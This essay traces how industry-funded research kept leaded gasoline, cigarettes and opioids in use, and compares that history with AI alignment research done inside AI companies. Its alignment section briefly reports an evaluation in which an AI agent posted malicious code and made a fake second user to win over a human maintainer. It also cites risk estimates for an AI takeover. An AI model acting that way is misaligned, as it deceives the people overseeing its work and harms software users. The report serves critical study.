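# Industry-Funded Safety Science in Leaded Gasoline, Tobacco and Opioids, and What AI Alignment Research Has in Common With It

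## Three products and the research that called them safe

Industry-funded safety science is research into whether a product does harm, paid for by the companies that sell it. Much of it is routine. Drug makers, for example, pay for the trials of their own drugs. But in the United States, it helped keep leaded gasoline, cigarettes and prescription opioids in wide use for years or decades after the first evidence of harm. Historians, courts and medical researchers have since worked out in some detail how that happened. Their findings are relevant to AI alignment research, a much younger field, because many of its researchers work for the companies whose systems they assess.

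### Leaded gasoline

Early car engines "knocked" when some of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment, which wasted power and limited how efficient an engine could be. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of gasoline stopped the knock. Kovarik (2005) points out in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, that it was neither the only remedy they had found nor technically the best. But a penny's worth treated a gallon. Sales began in February 1923. The next year GM, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey (now Exxon) began marketing the fuel through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation.

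The danger first appeared in the factories. In October 1924, five workers who made the additive at Standard's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died within a week, some after hallucinations and violent spasms. The companies replied that motorists were exposed to the compound only in very dilute form. In January 1926, a committee of six university medical experts, appointed after a Public Health Service conference, reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and asked for the investigation to continue. But independent research stalled for about forty years, while the industry funded its own at the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati under the physiologist Robert Kehoe.

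Researchers usually express a person's lead exposure as a blood lead level, in micrograms (millionths of a gram) of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood, or µg/dL. Older papers give micrograms per 100 grams of blood, which comes to nearly the same number. The measure mostly reflects recent exposure, because the body moves lead from the blood into bone. Kehoe put the threshold for poisoning at 80 µg/dL in adults and 60 in children, and Kovarik reports that these values remained the diagnostic criteria until 1980. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now uses a reference value of 3.5 for young children. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026) explains that this value marks the top 2.5% of American children aged one to five, and that the CDC knows of no safe level. Before industry, the human level was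 probably as low as 0.016, according to an estimate extrapolated from lead in bone and given in *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*, a position paper from a European Society of Hypertension working group.

The best-established harm is to children's brains. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL as small children. They estimated a total loss of 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier levels from the amount of leaded gasoline sold, which had closely matched changes in children's blood lead from 1976 to 1993. The figures for the worst-affected generation rest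 largely on that inference. They also include lead from other sources, although gasoline was the dominant one from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The same researchers later estimated losses in mental health, which were greatest among people born from 1965 to 1980, according to Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024).

Estimates of deaths are much less settled. Bellinger (2024), in *Lead Poisoning*, a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, attributes 5.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2019 to lead. A newer study led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation puts the figure at 3.5 million for 2023, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* estimates about 1.5 million for 2021, with an uncertainty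 range that includes zero. All three figures are worldwide totals for lead from every source. Such estimates are difficult partly because, as the European hypertension group points out, pollutants and other causes of heart disease tend to occur in the same people, which makes lead's own share hard to isolate.

### Cigarettes

Cigarettes deliver nicotine, an addictive drug, in smoke that damages nearly every organ. Smoking became a mass habit in the first half of the twentieth century. A few large companies, including Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds, sold most of the cigarettes in the United States. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published on the association between smoking and lung cancer in 1939. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer et al., 2024) dates the confirmation of that association to a 1950 article in the Journal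 of the American Medical Association. The Framingham Heart Study linked smoking to heart disease in the 1960s.

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke, according to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). About 1.2 billion people still use it. *The Toll of Tobacco Around the World*, a summary by the campaign group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, gives the usual figure of 100 million deaths for the twentieth century.

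### Prescription opioids

Opioids act like opium. They relieve pain, but they can cause addiction, and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. Doctors had long given them to dying patients and after surgery. In the 1990s American doctors began to prescribe them much more freely for chronic pain, often as OxyContin, the slow-release oxycodone pill that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. *The Opioid Industry's Legacy*, a 2024 commentary by Kolodny and Bohler, describes how opioid prescriptions rose sharply from 1996 to 2012 and addiction rose in parallel.

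The CDC counts about 806,000 deaths from overdoses of prescription and illegal opioids in the United States between 1999 and 2023. Prescribing drove the first wave of deaths, heroin drove a second from 2010, and illegally made fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid, drove a third from 2013. Deaths involving prescription opioids peaked at 17,029 in 2017 and had fallen to 10,851 by 2024, according to figures from the health-policy organisation KFF in Pain News Network's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Down Significantly*. Deaths from all opioids fell from 55,296 in 2024 to a provisional 44,564 in 2025, according to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). These counts don't show how many people who died of heroin or fentanyl had started on prescription opioids.

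Until recently, the federal survey that measures opioid addiction did not ask people who took the drugs as prescribed about addiction, so addiction among patients went largely uncounted. Kolodny and Bohler say the survey's designers had in effect accepted the industry's message that such patients almost never became addicted. Once the survey asked everyone with a prescription, its estimate of addicted Americans more than tripled, to 5 million, and 62% of them were taking their pills as directed. Kolodny and Bohler have both earned fees in litigation against opioid makers, but the figures come from the government. Settlements of the lawsuits exceed $50 billion.

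### When the evidence came and when the official view turned

| Product | Wide use | First serious contrary evidence | Who spoke for its safety | When the official view turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | On sale 1923; in nearly all US gasoline within a few years of 1926 | 1924, deaths of refinery workers; 1965, Clair Patterson's paper on lead in the general environment | Ethyl and its parent companies; the 1926 expert committee; Robert Kehoe | 1976, when a court upheld federal restrictions; off the US market by 1986 |
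| Cigarettes | First half of the 20th century | 1939 and 1950, studies of lung cancer | Cigarette companies and the research bodies they funded | 1964, Surgeon General's report |
| Prescription opioids | From 1996, for chronic pain | From about 1999, rising overdose deaths | Manufacturers; pain specialists, professional societies and medical boards with industry money | 2011, CDC report on overdoses; 2016, CDC prescribing guideline |

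The half-century in the first row starts with the deaths in 1924 of workers who breathed concentrated vapour, and those deaths did not show what traces of lead in the street would do to everyone else. The court ruling came eleven years after Patterson's paper, so most of the delay fell in the earlier decades, when hardly anyone outside the industry was taking measurements. Opioid deaths, by contrast, were in official statistics all along. By 2007 the rate of fatal drug overdoses was about three times that of 1991, and CDC's *Vital Signs* report of November 2011 attributed most of the increase since 1999 to prescription drugs.

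The cases also differ in what the experts believed. For both lead and opioids, most recognised experts agreed that the product was safe enough to use as people were using it. Nobody thought concentrated lead was harmless, and in the 1920s Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale publicly opposed leaded gasoline. But by mid-century the standard view was that ordinary exposure did no damage. The consensus on opioids even shaped a government survey meant to find addiction.

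With tobacco, by contrast, most experts had concluded by the time of the 1964 report that smoking kills, and many had done so earlier. The companies responded with a manufactured dispute, a public controversy that an industry pays to keep going after most experts have made up their minds. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, after the public relations executive John W. Hill persuaded them that supporting science was better than shunning it. Braun and colleagues note that tobacco companies still maintained in 1999 that the health hazards were unproven, although some of their own scientists privately disagreed.

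The difference matters to anyone who relies on experts. A senator who consulted the leading authority on lead in 1960 would have received a wrong answer, while a senator asking about smoking in 1970 could have gotten the right one by asking cancer researchers and ignoring the companies. Tobacco is therefore a better example of how an industry can delay action on a correct consensus, and lead and opioids are better examples of how a field can come to hold a mistaken one.

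### Structural features and fraud

A structural feature is an arrangement of money, jobs, access or rules that shapes what a field finds without anyone having to lie. In the first years of leaded gasoline, for example, the US Bureau of Mines tested engine exhaust on animals for GM, under a contract that gave GM control over the results and the timing of their release. Even if every scientist at the Bureau was honest, the public would learn of the work only on GM's terms.

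There was also fraud. In April 1925 Thomas Midgley, who ran the GM laboratory that developed tetraethyl lead, told the American Chemical Society that it was the only available material that could reduce engine knock. Three years earlier he had written that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce it. A few months after the industry repeated Midgley's claim to the Public Health Service, Standard Oil's Frank Howard wrote to Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, that benzene blends were equal or superior to leaded gasoline. Kettering's public claim was narrower. He conceded that other fuels worked and said only that they could not serve for most gasoline. Kovarik finds no truth in the claim that lead was the only option, even on a generous reading.

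Proving fraud requires showing what someone knew, which often takes a lawsuit and internal memos. Structural features such as a contract, a salary or a publication rule are usually easier to establish, and they continue to affect research when honest people replace dishonest ones. Company-funded research can still be correct, so these features are a reason to check a finding but don't by themselves make it wrong.

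### Alignment research in 2026

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on checking whether they do. A central technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. Its weakness is that a bad answer can still earn a high rating. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a case from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Claude, Anthropic's model. An agent running on Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task, then created a fake second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. The institute is a government body, but much alignment research is done inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the systems. Paul Christiano, the researcher behind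 learning from human feedback, worked at OpenAI.

As of December 2026, there is no consensus that alignment is solved. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that nobody knows how to keep an AI more intelligent than people under control. He and Christiano described learning from human feedback as a temporary measure. Christiano opened his first lecture by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, by which he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Two speakers can't represent the whole field, but Christiano helped to create its most widely used technique and has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation,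 and he would be unlikely to say this in public if the field had settled on a reassuring view.

Alignment research today therefore has no agreement like those about lead in 1960 or opioids in 2000, so the comparison has to be conditional. If experts did come to agree, wrongly, that AI systems were aligned well enough for the ways people were using them, what would keep that agreement in place?

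## Lead: how one industry-funded laboratory came to dominate its field

Tetraethyl lead had already killed workers at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's in Deepwater, New Jersey, before the five Bayway workers died in October 1924. Few people outside the companies knew about the earlier deaths. A local newspaper editor told the New York Times that DuPont suppressed news about the Deepwater plant. The historians Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) that the Times eventually found more than 300 cases of poisoning there in two years. Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths across the three sites, while Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, gives 13 to 15.

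The companies gained more control over the Bureau of Mines study as the work went on. The agreement of September 1923 restricted press reports but left the Bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924 GM obtained the right to see manuscripts first "for comment and criticism". Two months later Ethyl had the word "approval" added, which amounted to a veto. The companies did not keep silent themselves. In July 1924 Graham Edgar, a research director at GM, wrote to the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger from exhaust. This was selective reporting, the practice of sharing real results only when they favour the product.

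Public health officers also read an unsigned editorial in the American Journal of Public Health that cited reports of "complete safety". Emery Hayhurst, a respected industrial hygienist at the Ohio Department of Health, wrote it. Rosner and Markowitz found a letter in the National Archives that he had signed as a consultant to Ethyl.

### The conference of May 1925

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called representatives of industry, labour and public health to Washington on 20 May 1925 to discuss leaded gasoline. He had little power to act on their conclusions. He told them that no federal law let his service control the shipment of such a substance between states, even if it proved harmful, but that he had received assurances that no police measures would be necessary (US Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925).

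The critics had calculations but hardly any measurements of people. Yandell Henderson of Yale used carbon monoxide levels in New York's streets to estimate that a man spending ten hours in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead. He cited another scientist's view that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard estimated that adding lead to all the country's gasoline would release 50,000 tons of lead a year. He was not certain that this would poison anyone, but because the lead would reach so many people for so long, he wanted proof that it was not poisonous before sales resumed.

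Most of the public health officials present did not go so far. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said the health statistics of large cities gave no grounds for a ban. Hayhurst argued that if the fuel was dangerous, 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings.

Robert Kehoe was 31 and had earned his medical degree five years earlier. GM had hired him the year before to investigate the hazards in its plants. The list of participants places him under the Cincinnati College of Medicine, not Ethyl, though he spoke openly of his association with the company. He said distribution "will be discontinued from that moment" if anyone could show an actual hazard in handling the gasoline or in its exhaust. But he argued that a material so useful for saving fuel should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions".

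Alan Loeb, who wrote two studies of the episode in the 1990s, gave the name "Kehoe rule" to the resulting principle that a product stays on sale until critics have shown actual harm. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) draws on Loeb to explain how the rule moved the burden of proof. The fuel would stay on the market for as long as the argument was unresolved. Lead builds up in the body, so any harm from street air might take years to appear, and it could appear only if sales went ahead. Somebody would then have to pay for the research to find it, and the Public Health Service had told the conference that it lacked the money even for the first study. The companies already held most of the data. Any study that found harm would leave some uncertainty, which the industry's scientists could point to. Kehoe also did not say how much evidence would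 be enough or who would judge it, and nobody could have enforced his promise in court.

Loeb concluded that Ethyl did well whether or not lead was harmful. If lead turned out to be harmless, Ethyl had been right to sell it, and if not, the company would have had many years of sales before anyone could prove the harm, while the public carried the risk.

Requiring proof of safety has difficulties too. M. DeM. Touart, a New York hospital director, proposed withholding the fuel until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous, which no experiment can do for every person and every dose. J. F. Cole, defending leaded gasoline in 1975, complained that its critics demanded proof of safety without ever defining "proof". He had a point, but it applies equally to Kehoe, who demanded proof of harm without defining it. A thorough investigation before sales resumed, with the funding and the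 standard of evidence settled in advance, would have been a middle course that did not require anyone to prove a negative.

### The 1926 report and its follow-up

The conference resolved that the Surgeon General should appoint seven experts to study the hazard, and that only public money should fund their work. Ethyl also suspended sales. Rosner and Markowitz date the announcement to the end of the conference, while Nriagu dates it to 5 May, two weeks earlier. The earlier date fits better with Aub's remark at the conference about putting the product on the market "again". Alice Hamilton, who had opposed the fuel at the conference, thought the meeting was a great step forward because university scientists would now decide instead of the companies.

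The committee had about seven months and studied 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati: 134 drivers and garage workers who had been around leaded gasoline, 57 similar men who had not, and 61 workers from two factories with heavy lead dust. The drivers had been exposed for about two years. Doctors found some damaged red blood cells but no outward signs of lead poisoning.

The committee relied on a test from Ethyl's own laboratory to assess everybody else's exposure. Ethyl's researchers could account for so little lead in the exhaust that they assumed 70% had stayed in the engine. They traced half of the remainder to the crankcase oil, which left about 15% to reach the street. Kovarik objects that an engine can't keep storing lead indefinitely. Kehoe himself later gave a range of 25% to 75% or more for city driving, and added that much of the lead left behind at low speeds comes out later in flakes.

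The committee applied Kehoe's standard in finding "no good grounds" for a ban, which did not mean that its members thought the fuel safe. They warned that with longer exposure, even the slight storage of lead seen in these men might eventually lead to recognisable poisoning in susceptible people, or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". One member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, wrote on the draft that it should say outright that the time allowed had ruled out a larger study. He also wanted an intensive search for less poisonous additives. The text in the files of the US Public Health Service has seven signatures, although Kovarik counts six experts. It ends with a request that the Surgeon General ask Congress for money to continue the work.

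The government never carried out the follow-up. The industry had already begun its own research. Kehoe and Edgar, by then at Ethyl, had presented a study of the hazards of distribution to Ethyl's board in November 1925, according to a list filed with the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning's *Progress Report No. VI* (1925). Kehoe explained in a 1928 report that, since there was no evidence of immediate danger, "it was thought" that such extensive studies should continue at the industry's expense and not the public's.

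Nriagu reads this as advice that the Public Health Service took. But in that sentence Kehoe was only describing the decision two years later, and he did not say who made it. He also said the service would supervise the work, which Nriagu's quotation omits. The decision reversed the conference's resolution on public funding, and the party with the most to lose from an unfavourable answer paid for the research.

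### The Kettering Laboratory

The laboratory opened at the University of Cincinnati in 1930, and Kehoe directed it until 1965. According to Nriagu, the lead industry built and equipped it, financed most of Kehoe's research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director from 1925 to 1958, so for 28 years he ran both the main laboratory studying the product and the medical department of the company selling it.

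His standing in the profession was just as high. At various times he was president of the American Academy of Occupational Medicine and the American Industrial Hygiene Association, and vice chairman of the American Medical Association's Council on Industrial Health. A physician or state official who wanted an expert on lead would have had good reason to choose him.

In an undated letter, Kehoe told the president of his university that the laboratory was then "the only source of new information" on health standards for lead, and that its conclusions shaped the views of responsible officials in the United States and abroad. An official of the Public Health Service remarked that it was extremely unusual in medical research for one small group to do all the work. *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of childhood lead poisoning, describes American research on lead after the early 1920s as dominated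 by the industry, and by Kehoe in particular. Research on a question is funding-dependent when those who profit from one answer pay for most of it. Lead was an extreme case because nearly all the research came from one laboratory.

It also meant that few outsiders could check the results. The laboratory's central work was a series of experiments, begun in 1937, in which volunteers swallowed or breathed measured amounts of lead. The anti-knock industry alone paid for the experiments until 1962. In his 1966 written statement for the Senate, *Statement Concerning the Hygienic Aspects of Lead in the Human Environment*, Kehoe acknowledged that he had published the details only "somewhat briefly" and said that the full results awaited a monograph.

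Editors also asked Kehoe to judge other people's work. In June 1959, McCord, the editor of *Industrial Medicine and Surgery*, thanked "Dear Bob" for his comment on a manuscript about tetraethyl lead. He said he would reject the paper without mentioning Kehoe's name, and asked if he could send "an occasional other troublesome one" (McCord, 1959). Editors normally keep reviewers anonymous, and the paper may have been bad, but the letter shows that an editor saw Kehoe as the person to consult about awkward manuscripts on the subject six months after Kehoe had retired from Ethyl.

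Kehoe did not always recommend rejecting the papers he reviewed. In 1965, he reviewed a paper by the geochemist Clair Patterson, which argued that Americans carried far more lead than was natural. Kehoe called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but advised the journal to publish the paper because he expected its faults to be obvious.

### The Senate hearing of 1966

On 8 June 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, told a Senate subcommittee that lower levels of lead might cause subtle but serious harm, especially to children and pregnant women. Kehoe testified the next day (US Senate Committee on Public Works, *Air Pollution Abatement*, 1966). He said that no other air pollution problem had been studied so intensively or "with such definitive results", and that questions remained but the situation was "in no sense urgent".

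Senator Edmund Muskie, the chairman, asked Kehoe whether switching to a substitute that did everything lead did, but was not toxic at all, would be desirable for health. Kehoe would not accept the premise. He said that "we must investigate every material that we introduce into our environment", because there are unknown effects. That meant investigating the alternatives before anyone sold them, which is what Aub had asked for with lead in 1925. Muskie put the question several times before Kehoe agreed that he would be glad to trade any risk for certain safety.

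Muskie also pressed Kehoe on traffic. Kehoe maintained that there was "not the slightest" evidence that lead intake had risen in Cincinnati since 1937, though the number of cars had grown enormously. He attributed the lack of a rise to cleaner coal burning and better traffic flow. After a long exchange, he conceded that lead in the air would very likely rise with the number of cars, and that his conclusion was tentative about the future.

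Kehoe was more careful on the most important point than his critics have made him sound. Muskie asked whether medical opinion agreed that lead did no harm below the level of outright poisoning. Kehoe said that there was no consensus, and that few people would be as certain as he was. When Muskie asked, "But you are certain?", the transcript shows that Kehoe began his reply with "Not certain about it" and said he was speaking of probabilities. He also said that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive, and Needleman presents the reply as just that boast. Kehoe had also just told the senators that thirty years of observing lead workers was good evidence but "not absolute proof".

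Kehoe made these admissions late in the questioning. His prepared testimony was that the problem no longer needed urgent attention, and a busy legislator would have come away with that message. Anyone who knew what to ask could have drawn out his reservations, but few people outside the field knew, and by Kehoe's own account most of the research they could have consulted had come from his laboratory.

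### Official bodies and the same few experts

The Public Health Service resumed work on lead in the air in 1961 with a survey of Philadelphia, Cincinnati and Los Angeles. The group guiding the survey included health agencies, the American Petroleum Institute, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, DuPont, Ethyl and the Kettering Laboratory. Patterson told the same Senate subcommittee that health agencies violated their duties when they worked with an industry to decide whether its product endangered the public.

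In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was under pressure to regulate leaded gasoline. It paid the National Academy of Sciences, the country's most prestigious scientific body, for an independent assessment. Needleman, drawing largely on a 1975 book about the Academy by the journalist Philip Boffey, writes that the staff asked people they knew and trusted to suggest members. The consultants they chose included Kehoe and Lloyd Tepper from the Kettering Laboratory, three DuPont scientists and one from Ethyl. Gordon Stopps of DuPont, who had argued for years that tetraethyl lead was harmless, wrote the sections on adult epidemiology and lead additives.

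The committee did not include Patterson, John Goldsmith, who headed epidemiology at California's health department, or Harry Schroeder of Dartmouth, who had studied the effects of low doses across generations. All three had done important work on lead and were worried about it. An Academy employee told a reporter from *Science* that Goldsmith and Schroeder might have been disruptive. T. J. Chow, who had measured lead in Greenland ice, took part only as a consultant, and wrote to object that companies' employees were writing chapters on their own products. The Academy answered that people served as individuals, for their competence, regardless of where they worked.

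That is a reasonable principle, and a committee on lead additives could hardly have ignored everyone who had worked with them. But the Academy applied it unevenly, trusting industry scientists to set aside their employers' interests but not trusting two government and university scientists to set aside their own opinions.

*Airborne Lead in Perspective*, the resulting 1972 report, found no conclusive evidence that lead in air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre raised the lead in people's blood, and no evidence of harm at low levels. The industry publicised the report as showing that airborne lead was safe. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, the EPA did not base its own health assessment on the report because so many contributors had ties to the oil and additive companies. By then the agency had other research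 to use. Patterson served on the Academy's second committee on lead, assembled later in the decade, and its 1980 report included a chapter of his dissent.

### Patterson's contracts

Patterson had also suffered professionally for his position, by his own account. After his 1965 paper, he wrote, visitors from Ethyl tried to "buy me out" with research support that would yield favourable results. He replied with a lecture predicting that scientists would one day show that Ethyl was poisoning people. Afterwards the Public Health Service did not renew a contract he had held for many years, and neither did the American Petroleum Institute. He also wrote that trustees of his university, the California Institute of Technology, tried to have him dismissed.

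The evidence for this is largely a letter that Patterson wrote in August 1992, more than 25 years later, to Needleman, an admirer who had spent years studying lead in children. Kovarik tells much the same story with small differences, such as pressure on a dean instead of a department chairman. There is little reason to doubt that the contracts ended, but it is harder to know why, since agencies drop projects for many reasons and the letter gives only Patterson's side. The files of the two funders would be better evidence. Patterson kept his job and found other money, so if someone meant to stop his research, they failed.

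### The defence of Kehoe

In *Kettering Laboratory*, a letter to the American Journal of Public Health, Suskind (1990) called the laboratory "a pioneer in lead research". A good deal of evidence supports that description. Nriagu, one of Kehoe's harshest critics, credits him with greatly influencing industrial hygiene and with the idea of controlling a workplace hazard by setting a safe concentration in the air. At the 1925 conference, Kehoe argued for preventing illness among lead workers instead of treating it afterwards. By then Ethyl had followed medical advice and removed the concentrated fluid from filling stations, so attendants no longer mixed it by hand. Lead poisoning had killed workers within days in 1924. Kehoe told the Senate in 1966 that plants following the safety rules had gone thirty years without a case of poisoning.

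Kehoe also defended the funding itself. He wrote that in the 1920s and early 1930s American universities, government and industry had an "appalling lack" of facilities for this research. He argued that companies should pay to study the hazards they created because they were responsible for them, and that his university's agreements with them protected its independence. He feared that cynicism about scientists' motives would end a useful arrangement. His argument is strongest for factories, where a company needs to know what is making its workers ill and can act on the answer quickly. It is much weaker for the public, because Ethyl could fix a dangerous factory and keep selling lead, but would have to stop selling it if the exhaust was dangerous.

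All of this could have happened without Kehoe being dishonest. In *The Polluters*, a review of a history of industrial pollution, Howard (2011) observed that the scientists who helped polluters were often well-meaning people who thought they knew best how to manage the problem. The letters and contracts show who paid, who could veto a publication and who held which post, but not what Kehoe would have concluded on a government salary. Historians looking for industry influence will also naturally quote the letters that show it.

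Kehoe said that official investigators in other countries had confirmed his findings, which was his best evidence that industry funding had not determined them. A committee of the British Ministry of Health investigated leaded gasoline in 1928 and 1929, and a Swiss government commission did so from 1947 to 1960. By his account, the British investigators also checked his early methods and found them adequate for their time. If he was right, public funding alone might not have exposed the danger any sooner. A government laboratory that used the same methods and the same idea of a normal lead level could have made the same mistake, though a second laboratory would at least have had a chance to notice it.

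## Tobacco: what internal documents and court findings show

Historians of leaded gasoline have had to work from archived letters, reports and hearing transcripts. They know far more about the cigarette companies because lawsuits forced those companies to hand over millions of internal pages. The industry's research council alone put more than 1.6 million pages on a public website, according to McAllister (2005), *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. McAllister was the council's last scientific director and was still its paid consultant when he gave this sworn testimony for the companies. The European Environment Agency's *Tobacco industry manipulation* notes that nobody has comparable insight into most other industries.

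A memo can show what one executive wanted, but the grant records are a better guide to what the council did, which was sometimes different.

### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the "Frank Statement"

Late in 1953, three researchers added to the evidence against smoking by reporting tumours on the shaved backs of mice they had painted with cigarette tar. Then, in mid-December, the heads of nearly all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December, while TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a page on a website critical of the industry, gives the 14th.

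The companies turned to the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. According to TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, the firm's president, John Hill, preferred demanding more science to a flat denial, which would look self-interested. The demand also "implied that existing studies were inadequate or flawed", as the historian Allan Brandt writes in a passage quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*.

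On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. They said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was to blame, and that there was no proof that smoking was one of them. They promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" would run the research, with advice from scientists who had no stake in cigarettes. Sales would continue while the research went on, as under the Kehoe rule.

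It was reasonable to say in 1954 that the authorities disagreed. Even Judge Kessler, who later ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), found that scientists had not reached a consensus before the Surgeon General's 1964 report. But the companies had settled on the campaign's purpose before the research began. In a 1954 memo, Hill and Knowlton wrote that its clients wanted publicity that was "entirely 'pro-cigarettes'" and that the purpose of any activity should be "reassurance of the public". *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996), an investigation by *Science*'s news staff, quotes the memo.

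### The council's board and its grants

Hill and Knowlton ran the committee for its first few years, from an office one floor below the firm's own in the Empire State Building. In 1964 the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research.

The scientists were qualified, and some were eminent. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, had founded the Jackson Laboratory, which pioneered the inbred laboratory mouse, and had managed the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. Outside researchers applied for grants, an advisory board of scientists reviewed the applications, and the director nearly always followed its advice. Peter Vogt, a cancer virologist on the board, told Science that it was "as clean a study section [grant review panel] as I've ever served on".

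From 1954 to 1999 the council spent about $317 million, not adjusted for inflation. It made 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications, many of them in leading journals.

Much of the money went to basic biology. The council helped pay for Avram Hershko's research on how cells mark proteins for destruction, and from 1978 to 1989 it supported Ferid Murad's work on nitric oxide, a gas that affects blood vessels. Both men won Nobel Prizes. McAllister confirmed that neither project used tobacco or tobacco smoke in the laboratory. Harold Varmus, who later directed the National Institutes of Health, received council money from 1984 to 1986 to study oncogenes, genes that can help turn a cell cancerous.

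These grants were agenda steering, which means paying for sound research on questions that lead away from the product's harm. Nobody had to falsify anything, and the scientists could publish whatever they found. But a study of how cells dispose of proteins was unlikely to help a smoker decide whether to stop. In 1959 Little listed the council's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. In 1963 Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked with the industry, described most of the research as "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory", according to TobaccoTactics.

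The companies could then point to the research as a reason to wait. In 1990 a class of ten-year-olds in New York wrote to R. J. Reynolds about the dangers of smoking. The company told their school principal that the industry had set up the council "in a sincere attempt" to find out what harm smoking might do. It added that despite this research, scientists still did not know what caused the diseases reported to be associated with smoking.

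McAllister defended the choice of topics by arguing that scientists knew fairly well by the 1980s what was in tobacco smoke, so the most useful experiments were those that explained how the diseases worked. He had a good example in the work of a council grantee in Houston, who helped to show in the 1990s how benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke, disables a gene that protects against tumours. This finding became part of the evidence for how smoking causes lung cancer.

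The council also paid for some research that tested tobacco directly. In the 1950s it supported two scientists in Buffalo, Bock and Moore, who successfully repeated the experiment with painted mice in 1958. The council's own annual report summarised their conclusion that cigarette tar was a weak cause of cancer in mouse skin. The council later spent about $12 million on contracts with one laboratory, largely for experiments in which animals inhaled smoke. The Surgeon General's 1964 report cited 38 publications from research the council had funded, and later reports cited such work about 450 times.

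These facts show that the council did not pay only for irrelevant work, but they are weaker evidence that it didn't steer research. The inhalation contracts made up about 4% of the total, and a citation count can't show what a neutral body would have found with the same money. The main harm from steering is that some studies are never done, and there are no grant files for those studies.

Some executives wanted more control over the council's research than they got. In March 1980 Seligman, a Philip Morris scientist, sent a colleague at the rival company Lorillard a list of "subjects to be avoided". The list included new tests for whether a substance causes cancer, and attempts to relate human disease to smoking. McAllister found no sign that the council ever received the letter, and he named grants on both subjects that it made or continued afterwards. But he acknowledged that in 1978 the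 council's directors, who represented the companies, had authorised lawyers to check that projects stayed within what the council was legally permitted to do. Those lawyers reviewed some grant applications for several years, and McAllister understood that they also represented one or more of the companies.

Sugar producers had used a similar approach to tooth decay. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) documents this using papers that a chemist left to a university library. In 1950 the Sugar Research Foundation said that it aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". It later helped fund work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that would break up plaque. A federal dental institute's 1971 call for research on preventing decay incorporated 78% of a report that the industry had submitted. Robert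 Hockett, who joined the tobacco committee's staff in 1954, had been the sugar foundation's scientific director. He would have known how the sugar industry's approach worked, but his move doesn't prove that the cigarette companies copied it.

### Special projects and the lawyers

From 1966 the council also handled money for "special projects". Tobacco companies and their lawyers chose these projects, which did not go through the council's normal scientific review. By 1991 they had spent about $18 million on 139 projects, which is not included in McAllister's total. Ernest Pepples, a lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1978 that one purpose was to find scientists and doctors "who might serve as industry witnesses in lawsuits".

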